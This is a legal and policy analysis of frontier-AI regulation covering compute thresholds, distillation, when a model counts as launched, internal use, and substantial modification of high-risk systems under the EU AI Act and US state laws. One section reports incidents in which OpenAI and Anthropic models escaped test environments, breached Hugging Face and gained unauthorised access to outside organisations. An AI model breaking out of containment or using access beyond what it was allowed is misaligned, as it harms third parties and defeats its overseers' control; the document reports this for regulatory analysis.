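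The three state laws use a single sentence to define which compute counts toward the threshold. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The laws have no express rule on synthetic data, so a developer near the threshold has to decide for itself whether to count the compute used to generate it.

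The six-times formula can also undercount the compute used in reinforcement learning. A model may make many attempts at a task for each one it learns from, and the formula omits the computation used for discarded attempts. The Commission's treatment of discarded synthetic data suggests that a provider should include that computation.

The largest omission is distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the teacher. Suppose Meta's 405-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of private training material. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating this material takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A student with 20 billion parameters then trains on 20 trillion tokens, including the new material, which takes another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's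 total is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's upper threshold, even though training the teacher took nearly four times that threshold.

How much this matters depends on which skills the smaller model learns. A model one-twentieth the size of its teacher won't learn everything the teacher can do, but developers distil models to pass on particular skills, and a hazardous one might be among them. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original version of New York's act covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended text has no such clause.

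### Crossing the line after release

A model can be under a compute threshold at release and over it a few months later, because later training adds to the total. Suppose a provider releases a model in Europe at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and has no duty to notify anyone. It then uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning to improve the model's programming, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^25. The Commission treats this as the same model, because it counts everything the original provider does after the main pre-training run starts as one life cycle. It expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout that cycle. The two-week notification period starts when the provider knows the total will pass 10^25, which may be when it approves the training budget.

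The same arithmetic applies in the US. If a developer has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and starts reinforcement learning that will use another 2 × 10^25, it becomes a frontier developer as soon as that training starts, provided it intends to finish. It must then publish a transparency report when it deploys the result. Once a model exceeds the threshold, the duties for later versions depend on whether the developer has "substantially modified" it. In the EU, a company that fine-tunes another company's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

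A running total catches growth that a single check at launch would miss, but when a model crosses the threshold may have little to do with how dangerous it is. A model at 9.99 × 10^24 could cross 10^25 because of a short round of fine-tuning that makes its answers more polite. Another could go from 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 after release, gain serious new abilities and never trigger a notification.

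### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's 2025 report counted at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP. An Epoch list that runs to about mid-2025 has 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that Epoch thought were probably below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may be below 10^26 FLOP.

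These counts are more than a year old, and the leading developers have released several new models since. Crowell & Moring, writing after Illinois had passed its law, still put the number above 10^26 at "only a handful". Epoch's median projection was about ten by 2026, some 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 scenarios range from 61 to 528, so the forecast is uncertain, but even the low figure is many more models than today's rules were written for. The projections leave out secret models and count a model and its later variants as one, whereas a law might require a report for each significant variant.

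The EU and US compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, but the largest training runs would grow that much in only about eighteen months under Epoch's median scenario, in which their compute increases 4.6-fold a year. Epoch concluded that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

The European Commission can adjust the 10^25 figure through a delegated act. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders could check this. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which does not have to follow them.

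### How well compute tracks danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. This complicated Epoch's attempt to infer undisclosed compute from test scores. It had to restrict its comparison to relatively efficient models, and it didn't use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because recent improvements would probably have made the estimate too high. As methods improve, models trained with 10^25 FLOP or slightly less can do more than earlier models trained with the same amount.

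That is a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of covered models is a reason to raise it. Which way to move it depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to other models. The EU's test is relative, since a model must match the most advanced ones to be covered. California defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by casualties and damage, but asks its Department of Technology to keep the definitions focused on frontier models.

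The two approaches treat last year's best model differently. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon then, it still can, even if better models now exist. Keeping the threshold at the frontier makes sense if defences improve quickly enough to make older models' abilities tolerable, which is plausible for software flaws that companies can patch but less plausible for pathogens.

Another weakness of training-compute thresholds is that they don't count the compute used when a model runs. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can often get better results by paying for more of that work or by running many copies as agents. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores because some of their performance came from run-time compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity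 to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

A training-compute threshold will still catch the largest reasoning models, because extra time to think helps most when a model already has the underlying ability, and because the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason counts as training compute. The threshold is less useful for a mid-sized model that becomes highly capable when a customer uses enough compute on each answer.

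Outsiders also have trouble checking the totals. Epoch tested its method on models with known compute and found that its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list.

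The Commission is better placed than an outside researcher to check a provider's compute total. A provider that notifies the Commission must report the total to two significant figures and describe how it arrived at it, and the Commission expects providers to document their assumptions. But a provider that concludes it is below the threshold sends nothing, so the Commission knows least about the cases most worth checking. The state laws don't require the transparency report to include a compute figure.

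Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this but reply that the number is only a first filter. It is easy to calculate, spares nearly all developers further work, and directs expensive testing to the few models that deserve a closer look. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, takes the opposite view in discussing the Korean act, calling compute thresholds blunt and arguing for oversight of performance instead. But someone would still have to decide which models to test, and requiring thorough testing of every model would defeat the purpose of a more targeted rule.

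The reply is stronger for the EU than for the American states. In the EU, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be covered, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Designation is the weaker of these two mechanisms because the Commission must first notice a model that its provider had no duty to report. In the three states, training compute alone determines whether a model is a frontier model. A very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not qualify, and no official can designate it. South Korea's further criteria can remove models from the covered group but can't add any.

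### Regulating the company instead

Another proposal is to apply the threshold to the company instead of the model. Many of the things that could go wrong at a frontier developer aren't specific to one model, such as weak security, careless use of unreleased systems by staff, or a habit of overruling the safety team. A company-wide rule also avoids arguments about whether two training runs produced one model or two, and an auditor can check spending or revenue from ordinary accounts.

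According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended act replaced these spending thresholds with California's revenue test. All three state laws now apply their heavier duties only to companies that have both a frontier model and high revenue.

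The company-level duties work well when models change. A large developer has to review its framework every year, and its summaries of internal risk are normally due every three months, whether or not it has released anything. Nobody has to decide first whether an update produced a new model. But a framework describes how a company handles risk in general, so a reader still needs an assessment of the particular model to learn what it can do. A rule that applied only at the company level would also miss a small developer with one dangerous model, unless it used a criterion other than size.

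Revenue is an odd measure of size here because an AI company can have vast resources and few sales, and California's instructions to its Department of Technology describe the intended target as "well-resourced" frontier developers. On the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million hours of chip time. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that costs roughly $112 million, which a start-up can raise from investors before it has a product. New York's old spending test would have covered such a company.

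There is still a decent case for using revenue. It protects young companies from costs they can't recover from customers, and a developer with few sales probably has fewer users, which limits some kinds of harm. But a small user base doesn't limit the harm from a single misuse or from theft of the model. The revenue test also lags behind a developer's growth. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 counts as large only from January 2028, so the models it releases in 2027, its year of fastest growth, need only the basic report.

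## What counts as a launch

Whether a law covers systems based on their use or models based on their training compute, the developer usually has until launch to finish its assessment. But AI companies rarely launch in one step. A company's staff may use a new model for weeks, and the company may then give it to a few customers and put it on a public comparison site before announcing it. If the developer treats a later step as the launch than the law does, it may finish the assessment too late.

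### The words that fix the date

The AI Act recognises two kinds of launch. Placing on the market is the first supply of a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Putting into service applies only to systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that this means supplying a system for its intended purpose in the EU, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use".

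A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for its own loan desk puts it into service on the day its staff first use it, even if it never supplies the tool to anyone else. The Act has no matching rule for models, so it's unclear whether a company that trains a general-purpose model and keeps it to itself has launched anything.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list many ways to place a model on the market, including through a download, a cloud service, a chatbot, a phone app or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model). A developer outside the EU can also take on duties because of what a customer does. If an American developer supplies a model to an American firm, and that firm sells a product in the EU that contains the model, the Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer clearly ruled out use in the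 EU.

Under California's SB 53, the transparency report is due by the time a developer "deploys" a frontier model, which means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The statute excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

The EU definition therefore depends mainly on whether a company supplied something commercially, while California's depends on why the company gave someone access. California's test fits the way AI companies work, but a company can misdescribe its purpose more easily than it can hide a delivery.

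### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Without this exemption, a provider might have to document every failed prototype. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

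Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems, and a test that meets all its conditions doesn't count as a launch. If the software firm wants to try its credit-scoring tool on actual loan applicants before it finishes the conformity assessment, it has to write a testing plan, register the test, accept supervision by the market surveillance authority and obtain the applicants' informed consent. The test can last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. The bank must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's recommendations.

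CERRE finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models or for systems that aren't high-risk. Article 60 also stops applying to a listed system when its provider uses one of the four exceptions to take it out of the high-risk class. If an authority later rejects the exception, the provider will have tested a high-risk system on the public without the Article 60 safeguards.

When outside users try a general-purpose model, either the trial is still pre-market testing or the model is on the market and its provider has the full set of duties, with little in between. The definition of real-world testing does little to settle which case applies, because it refers only to systems and their intended purpose, and developers build general-purpose models without settling on a single purpose.

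### Trials with outside users

Developers often put unreleased models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. There is a good case that such a model is on the EU market, since Europeans can use it through a web page and a model can be on the market even if it is supplied for free. The developer can reply that the site exists for evaluation, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their market launch. CERRE treats the question as open.

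A smaller problem is that a provider has to supply the model under its own name or trademark, and developers sometimes list test models under code names. A court would probably be reluctant to let a code name postpone a safety duty, but a developer could use the wording to argue that it does.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluation probably covers a short trial on a comparison site, so the transparency report isn't due yet. The exclusion is less likely to apply if the model stays up for months and people use the site as a free chatbot.

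In an A/B test, a company sends a random share of its users to a new version and compares the results with those of the old one. For a general-purpose model in the EU, whether this counts as a launch depends on how the company trained the new version. Further training a model already on the market doesn't make the test a new launch, because the Commission treats the two versions as the same model. The provider's existing duties continue, and for a model with systemic risk they include assessing the risk before key decisions. A version with its own pre-training run is a new model, and sending one European user in a hundred to it could be enough to count as a launch, because the definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of users.

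An A/B test of a high-risk system could count as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. In the second case, the change might be a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. If the new version's scores decide who gets a loan, it is hard to defend calling the test research. The software firm could instead run the new version alongside the old one and ignore its scores. This would protect applicants, but it might not keep the test within the exemption, because real-world testing is defined by a test's setting and purpose, not its effect on people.

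SB 53 leaves a different doubt about A/B tests, because it doesn't specify whose purpose is the "primary" one. The users want to get their work done, while the developer wants to evaluate its model. The more natural reading is that the developer's purpose counts, since the developer makes the model available. On that reading, a brief and genuine A/B test doesn't trigger the transparency report, even if thousands of customers take part.

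A private preview gives chosen customers early access, often to help the developer learn how well a model performs on specialised work. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is on the market once its developer first makes it available to another company in the EU that will build on it. One example in the guidelines is a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, so a preview confined to testing might still qualify for the exemption. A preview in which a bank uses the model for its daily work would be much harder to exempt.

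In California, giving a model to an outside safety tester doesn't count as deployment, but giving it to a bank that uses it to process loan files probably does, even if the contract calls the arrangement an evaluation.

These distinctions affect when a company must assess a model's risks. In July 2026 the European Commission stated that companies must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before placing the models on the EU market. A developer that assesses the risks while customers try the model in a preview is relying on the preview not counting as a launch.

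### Use inside the company

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to supplying products or services to others, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use that fails either condition as placing the model on the market. Recitals guide interpretation but can't create duties by themselves.

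A company that uses its own model to tidy up meeting notes therefore has no model duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. If it uses the model to rank job applicants in the EU, it probably has those duties. CERRE describes a harder case, in which a back-office model gradually becomes essential to a service for customers. The exemption ends once the model is essential, even though the company supplies the model to nobody and there may be no particular day on which that change happens.

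The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally doesn't cover internal use that meets both conditions. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". CERRE reads this as removing the internal-use exemption for those models, so the Act would cover the most powerful unreleased models. "Always" may instead apply only to models that have reached the market in some way, because the obligations fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider of a model by placing it on the market.

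*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would cover internal use and tests them against possible objections. The recital itself supports a short argument for coverage. It treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which includes the provider's own use. A developer that builds a coding assistant on its own unreleased model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin has therefore arguably placed the model on the market without selling anything. The argument is weaker if all the engineers are in San Francisco, because the own use has to take place in the EU.

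The developer might answer that its engineers are doing research, since Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo finds this exemption particularly complex. A model that both designs training experiments and repairs the company's billing software has more than one purpose. Even pure AI research is debatable when its product is the company's next commercial model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, considers the question especially important because AI systems that help build their successors often do so inside the company, before any release.

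SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A developer's staff aren't third parties, so internal use never requires a transparency report. But the statute defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's own development, storage and use of a frontier model. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so each developer has some freedom to decide when internal use has become extensive.

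The quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments go to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. A powerful model could be in use for most of a quarter before the state receives a summary that covers it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, notes that the Illinois law includes both development and deployment among its triggers, but the main disclosure duties in the US state laws still depend on deployment.

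### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. An assessment required only before public release might never have covered that model.

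The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, and by early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 providers. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lists security among the topics of the AI Office's first requests, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

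Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The Act's definitions strongly support this view. Placing a model on the market requires supplying it, and a company whose model escapes hasn't supplied it to anyone. Scannell also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

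The Commission has given different answers on whether the Act applies before launch. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Act's notification rule supports this, because it can require a provider to notify the Commission before training ends, and so before launch. But in October an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

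The comparison shows why a regulator would want the power, but not that the Act grants it. The Act includes effects on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, which describes what a provider must assess, but not in its definition of "placing on the market", which largely determines who counts as a provider.

The research exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that doesn't settle the question either. The companies meant to test their models in closed environments, so an accidental escape doesn't fit well with a definition about gathering data in real-world conditions. Even if the exemption didn't apply, the Commission would still need to identify a duty that applied to the company at the time.

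The Commission's case is stronger if the escaped model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in Europe. Under the guidelines, the two would count as one model, and the provider would already have a continuing duty to assess its risks. The case is weakest for a separate research model that the company never planned to release. Outsiders may not know which kind of model escaped. The guidelines also aren't binding, so the Court of Justice could reject the Commission's broad definition of a model.

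Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before release, and described the Act as product legislation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has said that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

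Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, it might not have a useful remedy. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but an unreleased model has no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies have kept their commitments under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents.

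SB 53 largely avoids the dispute about what counts as a launch, because it covers risks from development and internal use. But its threshold for catastrophic risk is far above the harm reported from these breaches. A large developer has to consider whether a similar escape could reach that threshold, and can lawfully conclude that it couldn't.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, drawing on a Bloomberg report, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent information requests and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On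 that theory, the violation would be the inadequate assessment before the test, and the Commission would have to show that a company can have a duty to assess a model it hasn't launched.

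## Retraining and updating a system already assessed

Most changes a provider makes to a high-risk system after its EU launch don't require another conformity assessment, but a "substantial modification" does. The high-risk duties only start in December 2027, so nobody has had to apply this test yet, and lawyers have to work from the Act's wording, older product-safety rules and commentary.

### The test in Article 3(23)

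The definition that the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page covers only changes made after launch. It has two steps:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, the change isn't a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it? Either effect is enough.

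The definition doesn't specify how precisely a provider must foresee a change. A provider that writes "we will retrain the model every year" has foreseen the retraining but not what the retrained model will do. Article 43(4) is stricter about systems that keep learning in use. It requires the provider to determine in advance how both the system and its performance will change.

It is often hard to tell whether a change affects compliance. The requirements cover areas such as risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and a system can meet several of these well or only just. A hiring tool whose accuracy drops from 90% to 89% meets the accuracy requirement less well, but may still meet it. CERRE thinks a change can affect compliance when the system meets the requirements "to a different degree", but suggests counting only significant effects on performance or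 on qualities such as bias and robustness.

The recital behind the rule, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* page, is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Moving a hiring tool to a new operating system could therefore require a new assessment even if every applicant's score stayed the same. The article requires an actual effect, and a recital can't override it. But "may" does reflect a practical difficulty. A provider can't know whether a change has affected compliance until it tests the changed system, so it may have to carry out part of a new assessment to show that it doesn't need one.

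The delayed technical standards should eventually make this easier. According to the European Parliament, a system that conforms to these harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so a provider could check an updated system against them.

Some of the changes that CERRE lists as potentially affecting compliance don't alter the software, such as new arrangements for human oversight and a transfer of control from the provider to the deployer. If an employer halves the number of recruiters who review a tool's rankings, oversight may well suffer, but it is less clear that this is "a change to an AI system", which the definition also requires.

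A change also meets the test if it alters the assessed purpose. That purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so a provider that describes it narrowly can make fewer later changes without altering it.

A substantially modified system is legally a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), in the European Commission's text, this applies even if the provider never distributes the modified version and the current deployer keeps using it. However, CERRE cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects the change didn't affect. A vendor that replaces a hiring tool's model would have to test accuracy and bias again, but it could probably reuse its description of how the tool keeps logs.

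### Where the test comes from

That guide is the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide", which covers EU rules for products from toys to lifts. As CERRE sets out, a changed product counts as new under the guide when it meets three criteria:

1. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
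3. Someone makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

For example, a dealer who fits a much stronger motor to a used saw and sells it has probably made a new product, but replacing a worn blade is a repair. The guide has a similar three-part test for software. Under the guide, updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

The Blue Guide requires both a change in the product and a new hazard or higher risk, whereas under the AI Act an unforeseen change of purpose is enough by itself. The AI Act also states explicitly that the modified system needn't go to anyone new, which suits software that vendors update on the customer's premises or in the cloud.

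The Act's definition of substantial modification doesn't include a risk condition, so an update that only reduces risk could still be one. A provider might reasonably argue otherwise, because Recital 128 ties the concept to the "commonly established notion" in product law, but the Blue Guide isn't binding. The EU's new Machinery Regulation will make a definition similar to the Blue Guide's binding from January 2027, though only for machinery.

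The closest parallel to the AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" is in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Both definitions cover changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. Under draft Commission guidance described by CERRE, the test for a software update is whether it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment didn't anticipate. Relevant factors include whether the update gives attackers a new way in, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The Commission has since published guidance on the law, which it announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

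Under those factors, an update that let a hiring tool fetch CVs from outside websites could count as a substantial modification, because a malicious file could now reach it, while a patch that only closes a security hole would not. CERRE thinks the AI Act can borrow the method but not the thresholds, since the Cyber Resilience Act covers only security. A retrained model can start to mark down older applicants without any attacker being involved. An equivalent list for AI might cover whether an update creates a new kind of error, shifts errors onto a different group, or makes a known error more frequent or more serious.

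Under the European Union regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain of its conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. For a pure security update, the answer under one law should therefore largely settle the answer under the other.

### A hiring tool changed in five ways

CERRE applies the AI Act's test to a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for use in ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined set of competencies. CERRE then considers different versions of what happens next, and leaves several of the answers open.

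In the most routine case, the retailer's HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This probably isn't a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment provided for retraining and the new version passes the same tests. If the assessment didn't cover retraining, the answer depends on the results, which an overall accuracy figure may not reveal. Suppose the tool was 90% accurate for applicants under 50 and for those over 50, and after retraining it is 93% accurate for the younger group and 84% for the older one. If a third of applicants are over 50, overall accuracy is still 90%. The six-point drop for older applicants could make the retraining a substantial modification, but the retailer will find it only if it tests by age.

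The retailer might instead leave the software unchanged but use it for every job it advertises, including accountants and store managers. CERRE considers this case ambiguous, because the wider use still falls under the same entry on the high-risk list. If the vendor rewrites its instructions to cover all jobs, there is a strong case that this is a substantial modification, since the system was assessed for entry-level retail work and nobody has tested it on accountants. If the retailer acts alone, it may not have made a "change to an AI system". The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that a provider could have expected. The argument that the retailer has not changed the system would be weaker if it also had to enter new competencies for the new jobs, because it would then have altered how the tool works.

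Third, HR might use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the score needed for the shortlist. This change is probably not substantial if it stays within a range that the vendor tested and documented. But while the vendor evidently expected customers to adjust these settings, it may not have assessed every adjustment the page allows. If a customer can give most of the weight to unbroken employment, for example, the tool could start rejecting parents who took time off, without any change to the code or training data. A vendor could avoid much of this doubt by restricting the settings to combinations it has tested.

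The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the accuracy of the tool's predictions. This is probably a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated the swap. It would probably still count if accuracy improved, because the definition covers any effect on compliance, harmful or not, and average accuracy can rise while results get worse for some applicants. A minor new version of the same model with nearly identical test results would be harder to classify. If another company hosts the model, the vendor may not control when it changes. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and assistance the vendor needs to comply, and advance notice of new versions would be an obvious term to include.

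In the clearest case, the retailer starts using the tool to assess current staff for promotion, using their performance reviews and attendance records, and also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who would fit the job. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate it. Promotion is a separate use on the high-risk list, and CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The vendor never trained or validated the model on staff records, and the video feature could introduce errors that a CV-ranking tool doesn't make. Either change alone would probably be a substantial modification.

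All these answers depend partly on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment, and CERRE points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A vendor can pay for more testing at the start and assess its tool for every kind of job, which lets customers extend their use freely. It can also save money with a narrow assessment, but then a customer that wants to use the tool more broadly may have to pay for reassessment.

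The test also applies to only one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and its score feeds a second that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that watches for deterioration after the operation. The third uses looser alarm thresholds for patients the first rates as low-risk. The first vendor, following a change plan, then recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now have a different distribution from the ones the other vendors used to validate their systems, and the third system may miss more deteriorating patients. No vendor has substantially modified its system, and the Act doesn't make it obvious who should reassess the combination.

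### When the customer makes the change

In most of the hiring-tool cases, the retailer made the change. Article 25(1)(b), on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, makes any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. A retailer that adds video analysis must therefore carry out the new conformity assessment and take on a provider's other duties, even though it may have little idea how the tool works. The vendor stops being the provider of that specific system but remains responsible for the copies its other customers use.

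The original provider has to help, and the July 2026 amendments made this duty more specific. The vendor must give the retailer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the tool's known limitations and ways it fails, and provide targeted access for testing and validation. The amendments also allow authorities to fine a company that doesn't cooperate. The duty doesn't override trade secrets, so the two companies may still argue about how much the vendor has to reveal.

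A provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exception makes sense for a general-purpose chatbot that a customer turns into a recruitment tool. It doesn't seem to apply to a product that was high-risk from the start, so a hiring-tool vendor probably can't use it to refuse help after a substantial modification.

CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the vendor about a modification. If the retailer doesn't report one, the vendor may send its next update to a modified system it has never tested. Contracts can fix this by requiring notice or forbidding modifications. Many customers will probably prefer to ask the vendor to make any large change, because the vendor already has the test data and the technical file, and because customers then avoid becoming providers themselves.

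### Systems older than the rules

Under a related test in Article 111(2), the grace period for systems already on the market lasts until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The July 2026 text sets the cut-off for being on the market at the start of the high-risk duties, which is 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools. Some commentary gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act.

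Only design changes made from the cut-off date onwards can end the exemption. The vendor of the hiring tool could therefore rebuild it completely in autumn 2027, put the new version on the market in November and keep the exemption. A similar rebuild in January 2028 would bring the whole tool under the Act. This gives vendors a reason to bring major redesigns forward, perhaps before they have finished testing them.

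The phrase "significant changes in their designs" differs from the term in Article 3(23), "substantial modification", but Recital 177 of the Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. The equivalence is imperfect because an exempt system has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no first assessment in which the vendor could have foreseen a change and no assessed purpose to compare with the new one. An authority would have to reconstruct the old design from manuals, contracts and version records, which the vendor had little reason to keep for such a comparison.

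The exemption is particularly unclear when only a system's purpose changes. If a bank starts using an old credit-scoring system to choose tenants, without altering the software, the system could stay exempt on the wording of Article 111(2) alone, because its design has not changed. But if the recital's equivalence holds in full, the new purpose should end the exemption.

The amending regulation's recital is slightly inconsistent about minor changes. It allows vendors to keep selling further units of an exempt system "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but then requires full compliance only after a significant change. A vendor that fixes a small bug has changed the design, but not significantly, so its position under the recital is unclear. The article itself refers only to significant changes, so the bug fix should not trigger full compliance.

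### Freezing a system or calling a change minor

The exemption gives private vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Suppose a lender's tool underrates people who recently moved to the country, and correcting this would require a new model and new data sources. A vendor that makes this change after the cut-off probably has to bring the entire tool into compliance with the Act, while the tool stays exempt if the vendor does nothing. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, would still apply to the exempt tool.

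Several things limit this incentive. A scoring model loses accuracy as the economy changes, and customers may switch to a competitor with a better product. Some banks may refuse to buy a tool that has never had a conformity assessment. If a vendor's software depends on a model hosted by another company, the vendor can't freeze it once that company withdraws the old version. A system is easiest to freeze when it runs on its owner's servers and nobody outside can judge how well it performs. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends by the 2030 deadline whatever the vendor does.

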